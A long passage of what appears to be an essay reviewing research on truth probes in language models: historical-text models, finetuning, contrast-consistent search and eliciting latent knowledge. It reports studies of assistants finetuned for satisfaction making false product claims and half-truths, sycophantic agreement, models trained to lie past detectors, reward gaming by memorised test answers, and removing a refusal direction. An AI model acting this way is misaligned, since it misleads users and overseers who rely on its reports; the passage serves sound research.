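Implanted facts compete with everything a model learned before. A model trained only on old text never learned the modern view, so it comes closer to the case of a whole society that is wrong. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" of the same design trained on web pages. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. This model predicts descriptions of later events less well than descriptions of earlier ones, which suggests that the cutoff mostly worked.

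Models trained on old text reproduce the prejudices of its time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of antisemitic writing. The larger one imitated a population report, with invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice. These outputs show that the models learned what was acceptable to print in newspapers of the time, but not whether any internal signal marks the prejudices as true.

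Nobody seems to have published truth probes of these historical models, so that question is open. A researcher could run a first test with existing materials by fitting a truth direction on facts that haven't changed since 1930. They could then use it in talkie and in its modern twin to score Sturgeon and colleagues' two kinds of falsehood: those people of an era believed, such as the aether, and those they would have rejected.

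Several things would complicate the test. Old text isn't consistently wrong, since a book from 1850 and one from 1925 disagree about much. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when asked what year it is, talkie gives a median answer of about 1860. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that surviving text over-represents literate and well-connected people, so what a model learns from it may differ from what most people believed. Some modern text also slipped into the training data, and talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models in talkie's later training, so researchers should probe the version that had only pretraining.

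### Errors that other text can expose

Even a high score for the aether in talkie wouldn't show that the signal follows common belief, because a state that tracks truth as well as the available evidence allows will be wrong whenever that evidence is misleading. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* reports that talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war, and a well-informed person in 1930 might have doubted it too. The same is true of the implanted facts, because a sensible person who read 40,000 apparently independent documents about baking cakes at 450°F would probably come to believe them.

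The experiments rule out an internal signal that tracks the truth regardless of what the training text says. When the text is consistently wrong and nothing in it exposes the error, models usually don't tend to favour the truth, and an internal "true" signal can mark the falsehood as true. This makes such a signal less useful for finding out where a whole society is mistaken.

The gravity example suggests that truth can still have an advantage over a shared error if it fits with a lot of other text. The true law of gravity has consequences for orbits, tides and satellites, all of which appear in the training text, whereas little else depends on the temperature at which people bake cakes. But the true law also appears very often, and frequency alone might protect it. To find out, researchers could try to overwrite two kinds of true fact: those that appear often but have few consequences, and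 those that rarely appear but follow from many other statements in the text. If fitting with other text matters, the second kind should be harder to overwrite than its frequency would suggest.

A stronger test would use a claim that every writer gets wrong but that a model could work out is false. Suppose every passage that compares the sizes of pies says that a twelve-inch pie is twice as big as a six-inch one of the same depth. It is four times as big, and the recipes in the same training text list four times as much filling. Suppose also that the model learns to predict the amounts of filling correctly. If its "true" signal is low for the claim that the pie is twice as big, the signal tracks more than what people say, but if it is high, the signal tracks what people accept.

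## What training on human and checked feedback adds

When every writer in the training text makes the same mistake, training on prediction alone does little to stop a model from repeating it. Later training adds rewards from outside the text. People rate the model's answers, or a program checks whether its code works and its proofs are valid. Some philosophers argue that a language model can't have beliefs without this kind of feedback.

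### A standard that prediction doesn't set

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) think it is too quick to argue from "chatbots know that Paris is the capital of France" and "knowing something involves believing it" to "chatbots have beliefs". Their reason is that we can learn from things that know nothing. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know which ones.

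They then grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. The philosophers call truth the standard of correctness for belief, because a false belief is defective simply by being false. I can imagine that I am the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if I believe it, I am mistaken, even if the belief makes me more confident in the kitchen.

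A model with only pretraining has no states that meet this description. Pretraining adjusts its states to help predict the next token, and a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. Hofweber and colleagues apply this even to a model with an internal picture of the world. If a simple but inaccurate picture predicted the text best, it would not be defective.

Finetuning can change the function of a model's internal states. Raters may reward answers for being truthful as well as for being helpful, concise or elegant. When they reward truthfulness, training selects those states for contributing to truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera could have the same effect if it influenced the model's states as sight influences ours, because perception has the function of showing how things are. Pretraining could also have this effect if developers chose the text for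 being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because its truth would not affect the states' function.

On this view, finetuning for truth also makes contradictions count as faults, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. A model that has only been pretrained may just be matching its data when it has contradictory states, since text from the internet contradicts itself.

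### What training selected a state to do

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use a similar argument to answer the more basic question of whether a model's states are about the world at all. They argue that a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying it. On the theory they adopt, functions come from a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so firing when no edge is present is an error.

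Text can supply the information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others, and a model could get information about it the same way. The function is harder to supply, since success at predicting tokens depends only on words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that finetuning for factual accuracy supplies it, because success then depends on how the world is. In a later blog post about the paper, they write that states which help a model give true answers persist through finetuning because of the information they carry. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone can also supply the function, mainly in domains with strict rules. For example, a model that learns to predict which moves are legal in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces.

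The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that finetuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has meaning, since pretrained models are already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output is separate from meaning, and that many simple organisms have meaningful states. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that a theory of how representations connect to things only adds another description of the connection.

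### Identical models with different histories

If function depends on history, then strangely, two identical models can differ in what their states mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence. If one model goes through pretraining and finetuning, and another goes through pretraining only but happens to end up with exactly the same parameters, they hold that any states that owe their meaning to finetuning in the first model lack that meaning in the second. Hofweber and colleagues' condition on text also separates identical models. If two developers train identical models on the same documents, but one chose the documents for their truth and the other found them by luck, only the first developer's model meets the condition.

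No probe or intervention could tell such models apart, because their activations would be the same on the ten-percent myth and on everything else. So the argument from function may establish what counts as a mistake for a state, but not how the state responds to a divergent statement. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still has the function of giving the temperature.

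We can infer something about what a model's internal state is likely to track from which property earned reward during training. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but selection favored them for the pumping, because only that kept animals alive. Similarly, if raters reward the answers they believe, an internal state helps the model earn reward by matching the raters' beliefs, and matching the truth helps only where those beliefs are right.

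### What raters are able to reward

Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the objection that human feedback may connect a model only to what raters believe, as a camera may connect it only to how things look. They leave the question open and compare it to old doubts about whether our own perception connects us to the world. But people can learn that they misperceived something from the consequences, such as falling through ice they misjudged, whereas a rater who rewards a myth moves on to the next answer without being corrected.

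A small calculation shows how much depends on what the raters know. Preference finetuning usually raises the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model originally gave to answer y, r(y) the average reward for that answer, and β a number that sets how strongly training holds the model to its original probabilities. The best compromise between the two aims is

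π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose a pretrained model gives the popular figure of ten percent 80% of the time and the correct answer 20% of the time. Each rater gives a reward of 1 to the answer they believe and 0 to the other. With β = 0.5, finetuning has these results:

| Source of the reward | Popular answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretraining only) | 80% | 20% |
| Raters, of whom 30% know the correct answer | 90% | 10% |
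| Raters, of whom 90% know the correct answer | 45% | 55% |
| A checker that is always right | 35% | 65% |

In the second row, training makes the myth more likely even though every rater is trying to reward the truth. Finetuning helps here only if more than half the raters know the answer. Hiring more raters reduces the effect of independent mistakes. If three raters are each wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But more raters don't correct a mistake they all share, just as more pretraining text doesn't correct errors shared across that text.

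The objection is therefore strongest for popular errors and much weaker for questions whose answers raters know or can look up. In both cases, the formula describes only the model's answers. A model could reach the new probabilities by changing how it uses an existing internal signal, without changing what that signal tracks.

### The truth direction before and after finetuning

Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after finetuning and found that probes transfer between the two versions. On statements about cities, a probe fitted on the pretrained model classified 81% of that model's activations correctly, and the same probe, unadjusted, classified 96% of the finetuned chat model's activations correctly. So finetuning had made true and false statements about cities easier to separate along a direction that already existed. On the other five kinds of statement, the probe's accuracy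 differed between the two models by less than four percentage points.

Du and colleagues also tried to switch the chat model's verdicts between "TRUE" and "FALSE" by adding either the pretrained model's direction or the chat model's own to its activations. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch, the effects of the two directions never differed by more than 0.04.

Refusal is a useful comparison because finetuning did reshape it. The chat model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed the chat model's own refusal direction, the rate fell to 1%, but when they instead removed the refusal direction found in the pretrained model, it fell only to 95%. If finetuning had built the truth direction, we would expect a result closer to this one, with the pretrained model's truth direction having little effect on the chat model.

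Copying activations from the pretrained model into the finetuned one almost always carried over the information that a statement was true, but copying in the other direction often failed. Finetuning apparently added new ways of representing facts without disabling the old ones.

These results add to the evidence that finetuning did not create this direction, but a direction that tracked social acceptability instead of truth would transfer just as well. The test prompts also ended just before the model would write "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction may partly represent which word the model was about to write.

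The direction survived equally well in a version of the model trained only on example answers, without any ratings, so it may have persisted because nothing in training acted to remove it. Its survival also seems to fit Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that useful states persist because they help with accuracy. Researchers could test these explanations by finetuning one copy of a model for accuracy and another for something irrelevant, such as brevity. If the direction survived equally in both, the reward for accuracy would not explain its survival.

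### Claims that please the customer

*Machine Bullshit* studies what happens when a model is rewarded for satisfying people who can't check the facts. In its virtual shop, an assistant can see each product's features, but the shopper sees only the price. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about a feature the shopper wanted, and compared Llama-3-8B before and after finetuning for users' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant said the cheapest product had the feature.

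| What the assistant knew | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of the finetuned assistant's answers got the highest satisfaction score. The assistant also told more half-truths, which mislead people without saying anything false. In the study's example, which comes from a different model, GPT-4o-mini, the answer mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. Half-truths in the shop also did more harm after finetuning. Each one lowered the shopper's eventual benefit by 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.49 before. An internal signal that marked each sentence as true or false couldn't detect half-truths, because each sentence would be true.

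The researchers wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the features or had stopped reporting them. They estimated its belief p by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of its answer. They then calculated

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and whether the model claims that the statement is true. This "Bullshit Index" is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after finetuning, while the beliefs changed less than the claims. The researchers conclude that the model still had the information but had become "uncommitted to reporting it".

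The index can also rise because a model needs less confidence before it makes a claim. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims that a product has a feature whenever its belief is above 0.5. The index is then 0.13. If the model lowers its threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although every claim still depends entirely on a belief. The finetuned assistant may have done something like this, because it was still most likely to claim the feature when the product had it and least likely when the product lacked it. In that case, the assistant would be unreliable but not indifferent to the facts.

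The estimate of belief is also open to doubt. Hofweber and colleagues define the strength of a model's belief in a statement in much the same way:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that agree when someone asks whether p is the case, and ds(p) is the total for replies that disagree. Because the method relies on the model's own replies, they warn that it fails for a model that has learned to lie. Training that rewards pleasant claims might teach a model to lie. A truth probe on the assistant's activations would be better evidence, but the study did not use one.

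So the shop experiment confirms that rewarding a model for approval can make its claims depart from facts it has been given. Hofweber and colleagues' argument concerns raters who reward truthfulness, so the experiment doesn't refute it. If shoppers had rated the assistant after the product arrived, they would have had a reason to mark it down for false claims.

### Agreeing with the user

Chat models also tend to agree with whatever the user has said, which is known as sycophancy. This seems to offer a direct test of whether a model's answers track truth or approval, because the two conflict when the user is wrong. But it is difficult to establish that the model had learned the correct answer.

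Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, such as from a user who had stated a wrong opinion. In a significant minority of cases, the models sided with the user against their own earlier answers. But an unsure model may change its answer in either direction whenever the wording changes. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies of all kinds, about 25% of the labels changed, including 46% in one of the two agreement settings. Many apparent cases of flattery were probably guesses that changed when the question was asked again.

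Activations give a finer picture. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) concerns models that reason in writing before they answer. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, the researchers used the activations to predict the quantity

log [P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer)]

The activations explained 74% of the variation in this number in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in the smallest model. So they carry a running measure of how far the model is leaning towards the user, which reflects the answer the model is heading for, not whether the user's claim is true.

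A model may have no single internal state for "this will meet approval", because it may represent several kinds of agreement separately. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes separate probes for agreement about facts and agreement about opinions, all of which scored above 0.90. In Gemma-3-12B, each probe's score fell by only 0.06 or 0.07 on the other kind of agreement, which suggests a shared state. The drops were larger in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.22 and 0.30. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) separated three proposed kinds of sycophancy perfectly using activations from layer 14 onwards, while a classifier given only the text was right 57.8% of the time.

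The evidence suggests that these states formed before raters who like agreement could have created them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared several directions for making a model give in when a user challenges its answer. The most effective one came entirely from a version of the model that had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Like the truth direction, the direction for giving in was available before preference finetuning, which may mainly change how often the model acts on it.

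We would most like to know whether a truth probe, fitted on ordinary facts, still marks a user's claim as false when the model agrees with it. This is plausible because Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing models asserted their characters' errors while the truth signal hardly moved. If the same happened with flattery, finetuning would have taught the model to write what pleases people without changing what its truth signal follows. If the signal instead moved towards the user's opinion, finetuning would have made the state itself follow approval, which is the bottom right cell of the two-by-two table.

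### Training a model to lie

Developers can also deliberately train a model to say false things in order to test lie detectors. Detectors that read the model's activations generally work fairly well when a prompt tells the model to lie, but much worse when it has learned to lie through training. After such training, detectors that read the model's written reasoning work better, at least when that reasoning openly mentions what the model is hiding.

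A lie detector may fail for several reasons. The training may have changed what the model represents as true, as Slocum and colleagues' documents did, so that there is no longer a lie to detect. It may instead have taught the model to produce a certain false sentence in response to a certain cue, without drawing on what it represents as true. Or the signal may remain somewhere the detector doesn't read. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) give a reason to take the second possibility seriously when they ask why a little finetuning on inputs and outputs should correspond to any process by which the model revises its beliefs.

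Hopkins and colleagues finetuned models as lie detectors that report whether they had just lied. On kinds of lie that were in the training data, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. A detector trained on one false claim of inability also detected another, in which a model pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with lies told in character. The detectors seem to have learned what particular lies look like instead of comparing a claim with the information the model has learned.

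### Rewards that don't depend on approval

Checked feedback removes raters' beliefs from the reward, as Hofweber and colleagues' objection requires. A proof checker applies fixed rules to each step of a proof, regardless of what mathematicians expect the result to be. A test runs a program and compares its output with the correct one. In the earlier example, a checker that was always right raised the correct answer from 20% to 65%, and would have done so no matter how many people believed the myth.

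Automatic checking also limits which subjects can be rewarded this way. No program can check how much of their brains people use, or how many dieters regain weight, by applying rules to a sentence. A checker also rewards any answer that passes. A program that has stored the answers to the test cases will pass without being able to solve the problem, so a state in the model that tracked "this will pass" could earn as much reward as one that tracked "this is correct". Passing and being correct are nearly the same for a complete formal proof, but they can be quite different for a short set of tests.

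Physical outcomes work in a similar way. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, the positions of the robot's body and the paths of its movements. At least some of these models' states survive training because they help the robot achieve a particular result. A robot that misjudges the position of a cup will fail to pick it up, even if everyone watching made the same mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a camera is enough by itself, because a model that takes in images may learn only patterns of pixels. They are stricter on this point than Hofweber and colleagues, although both accounts require the model's states to have the right function.

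### An answer the experts did not expect

Mathematics now has clear cases in which a model's answer differs from what most experts expected. One concerns how many steps it takes to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers, with n rows and n columns each. The usual method takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later work lowered the exponent to just above 2.37, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026).

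Many researchers hoped that the exponent of matrix multiplication would reach 2, the lowest value possible, since a method has to write down n² numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) remarks that opinions about this came down to "a sense of how the world should be". In October 2026, an OpenAI model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, and Shpilka (2026) worked out an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can have a lower one. An exponent of 9/4 contradicts the long-standing conjecture, described by Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, that multiplying matrices takes barely more work than writing them down.

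A model that could only repeat what experts believed would have favoured 2. So a model can depart from consensus and be right, which the view that language models merely echo accepted opinion can't explain. But for three reasons, the result doesn't settle whether the model has an internal signal that follows truth.

The proof is an output, and nobody seems to have published a probe of the model that produced it. So we don't know what the model's activations were when it processed "the exponent is 2", before or after it found the proof.

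The proof also departs from consensus only in its conclusion. A theorem may surprise mathematicians even though they agree that each step towards it is valid. A model that had learned extremely well which steps mathematicians accept could write one acceptable step after another and reach a conclusion that none of them expected, even if its internal signal tracked acceptability throughout.

Finally, an external checker can supply the sensitivity to truth. Suppose a model produces a valid proof only once in every 1,000 attempts and can't distinguish it from the invalid ones. If it makes 5,000 attempts and a checker rejects the invalid ones, the chance of getting at least one valid proof is over 99%. The model and checker together would then be very reliable, even though the model had no signal for truth. Real systems are surely more selective than this, but we can't tell from a correct result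 how much of the selection happened inside the model.

A better experiment would use a theorem that is absent from the training text and contradicts what most experts expect. Researchers would give a model either a valid proof or an equally polished proof with a hidden error, then measure its truth signal for the conclusion. If the signal rose only after the valid proof, even when the prompt included experts calling the conclusion absurd, it would be tracking something other than expert opinion.

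That would still cover only mathematics. Joshi and colleagues found that finetuning on true answers improved a model's answers on unrelated subjects, though the model may have learned a habit of debunking. Nobody knows whether rewards from proof checkers also improve answers on unrelated subjects. To find out, researchers could finetune one copy of a pretrained model on raters' approval and another on checked proofs, then compare both with the original on popular myths and unwelcome facts about health, history and money. If the copy trained on proofs had a more accurate truth signal on these questions, without having learned any new facts, checked rewards would have improved a general ability to track truth.

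## Why a successful probe may have found something other than truth

Comparing truth signals across models makes sense only if the probes track truth. Experimenters fit probes to labelled statements, so they need statements whose truth nobody disputes. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is easy to label. Levinstein and Herrmann give harder examples, such as "France is hexagonal" and the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. But undisputed truths are usually also widely believed and socially acceptable. On these statements, a probe that tracks common belief or acceptability matches the labels just as well as one that tracks truth, so the data can't identify which property the probe tracks.

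### Rivals that fit the same labels

Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe might track instead of truth. Six are narrower than truth because the sentence must be true and also meet one other condition: it contains no negation, reads like Wikipedia, is verifiable, is easy to verify online, is commonly believed, or is socially acceptable to assert. Three are wider because the sentence need only be true or meet one other condition: it is ambiguous, is asserted in textbooks, or is believed by most Westerners. The other two, acceptance by the scientific community and belief by some particular person, are defined without reference to truth.

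These rivals predict different results for divergent statements. The table shows what some of them, along with plain acceptability, predict for the ten-percent myth and the fact about regaining weight, with acceptability judged in the dieters' forum.

| What the probe follows | Brain myth | Diet fact |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Low | High |
| Acceptable to assert | High | Low |
| True and acceptable to assert | Low | Low |
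| True or believed by most Westerners | High | High |
| Accepted by scientists | Low | High |

Two statements are enough to separate truth from every alternative here except scientific acceptance. A test with only the brain myth would not separate truth from the third row, because a signal for "true and acceptable" also gives the myth a low score.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that truth and acceptability agree on 950 of 1,000 labelled statements. Of the other 50, half are true but unwelcome and half are false but acceptable. Of three probes, one follows truth but misclassifies 6% of statements of every kind, and each of the other two follows its own property perfectly.

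| What the probe follows | All 1,000 | The 950 | The 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, with some mistakes | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Acceptability | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| True and acceptable | 97.5% | 100% | 50% |

The acceptability probe scores higher overall than the truth probe, although it is wrong about all 50 statements on which truth and acceptability differ. Only those statements can show that it tracks acceptability rather than truth. Experimenters usually discard contested statements to keep their labels clean, which makes the problem worse. If they discarded 45 of the 50, the acceptability probe would score 99.5%.

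Mistaken labels would also favor the acceptability probe. If the people labeling the statements judged 30 of the 50 by acceptability instead of truth, the acceptability probe would match 98% of the labels, and a perfect truth probe would match only 97%.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that probes could fail in this way in practice. They fitted probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on a seventh. The probes classified about 80% of statements about scientific facts correctly. They then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three of the model's layers.

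| Test subject | Ordinary statements | Negations | Negations, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same score, so if it were right about 82% of the ordinary statements, it would be right about only 18% of the negations. The probes' actual accuracy on negations, 37–41%, was below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they relied partly on whether the words in a sentence usually go together.

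Further training helped little, as the last column shows. Those probes had trained on the ordinary version of every test statement and on labelled negations about the other subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

### Looking for coherence instead of labels

A probe might avoid the problem with labels by doing without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the model's activations that has the logical properties of truth. The researchers answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so exactly one of the two is true. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from each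 "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting which word came last.

The probe then gives the two versions, x⁺ and x⁻, probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) of being true. Training reduces the average of this loss over all the pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 every time. The second term penalises this, because it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

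Across five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one option, and probes fitted with labels were right 83.7% of the time. A prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 82–84%. So the method could recover correct answers that the model had stopped giving.

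The method did much worse when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because the experimenter chooses afterwards which side to call true. In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. Their average score was 0.97 or 0.99 for sentences without a "not" and 0.04 or 0.01 for negated sentences, depending on the layer.

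### Why coherence can't single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann explain the failure with elementary probability. For any claim A, the probability of A and the probability of not-A add up to 1. Let A be "x is true and most people believe it". Then

Pr(x is true and believed) + Pr(x is false or not believed) = 1

A probe is perfectly consistent if it assigns x⁺ the probability that a statement is believed and x⁻ the probability that it is not. The same is true for "acceptable to assert" or any other property, so satisfying the laws of probability doesn't show that a signal represents truth.

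Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a related result for the loss itself. Take any feature h that is either 0 or 1 for each question. Let the probe give h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

No probe can do better, whatever h is, even if h is just whether the question has an even number of letters. But the theorem shows only that such a probe is possible. A simple probe may not be able to compute h from the activations.

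Under both arguments, the probe can treat the two versions differently. Coherence counts for slightly more if the model represents a property of each sentence separately and the probe only reads that property. The table shows the loss for "People use only ten percent of their brains" and its negation.

| Property of each sentence | Myth | Its negation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0 |
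| Most people believe it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True and most people believe it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True or most people believe it | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Coherence is evidence against the two mixtures if the training pairs include divergent statements like this one. But it can't distinguish truth from majority belief, because most people who believe a claim also disbelieve its negation.

Acceptability also passes whenever people would approve of exactly one of the two sentences, but it fails when they would approve of both or neither. For example, it may be rude to say in a meeting that a colleague is attractive and equally rude to say that they aren't. An acceptability signal would be low for both sentences, and the loss would be 1. A search for coherence over many such pairs would therefore give some evidence against acceptability, without anyone having to decide which sentence is true.

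### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues also tested which features the method finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead separated the prompts perfectly by which word had been added.

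In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have been detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

That explanation doesn't work for another experiment, in which the model had to infer Alice's answer. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and she said this was because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given. The same probes did well on other topics.

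The probes were also sensitive to instructions that shouldn't affect what is true. On TruthfulQA, their accuracy with Chinchilla improved when the prompt told the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths. A method that ignores coherence and takes the direction along which the activations vary most made similar predictions to contrast-consistent search, so the search seems to find whichever feature is most prominent.

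The banana signal isn't a practical concern, because ordinary text doesn't end in random words, but the Alice example matters more. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so helps to predict what they write. Each person's beliefs are roughly coherent, so adding more tests of coherence won't rule out the possibility that a probe has found someone's beliefs instead of the truth.

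### The reporter and the diamond

The same problem is central to a research programme on future AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduce it with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond and is operated by an AI system. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. However, the footage can look just as good when the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

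To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable answers only for scenarios simple enough for them to understand. Training on those scenarios could produce either of two reporters:

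- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms and reports what is so.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every scenario where people are right, so their training loss on those scenarios is the same. If a plan is clever enough to fool the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes, as the acceptability probe did with the 30 mistaken labels.

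Rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's hidden state would penalise a human simulator, which uses only what a person could see, but it would not guarantee a direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the hidden state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible situations that fit the video. Its answers would vary with the hidden state but give no information about the diamond.

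A truth probe is a very simple reporter, far too small to work out for itself what a person would think. But a language model has already learned to predict what people write, so it may compute what a person would think, and a probe that reads this from the model would act as a human simulator. The vault example concerns mistaken belief, not social approval. In a version about acceptability, the reporter would give the answer its audience would welcome, and its training loss would also match a truthful reporter's as long as the audience welcomed the right answers.

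### A general direction and a direction that "not" reverses

Later researchers have answered parts of this criticism, starting with negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures by two directions in the model's activations. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The direction t_P points from false to true for ordinary statements but from true to false for negated ones.

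A probe fitted only on ordinary statements can't separate the two directions, so it uses their sum, t_G + t_P. For a negated statement, measured from the topic's average, that probe reads

τ·(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe classifies negated statements backwards. If the lengths are equal, it does no better than chance. Fitting the probe on both affirmative and negated statements lets the experimenter isolate t_G.

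With this method, probes on LLaMA3-8B were right about 94% of the time on ordinary and negated statements about unfamiliar topics. They were right 75% of the time on sentences joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data. When the model played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, the probes distinguished clear lies from honest replies 95% of the time, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

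*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%, and probes fitted on ordinary statements about cities misclassified almost all of the negated ones. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used, each direction accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probes worked on negated statements. The two directions may therefore reflect a stage in the model's processing, before it has finished combining "not" with the rest of the sentence.

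This doesn't explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. Bao and colleagues suggest that the model was the cause. They fitted probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the finetuned version of that model. A probe can beat chance and still make many errors, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

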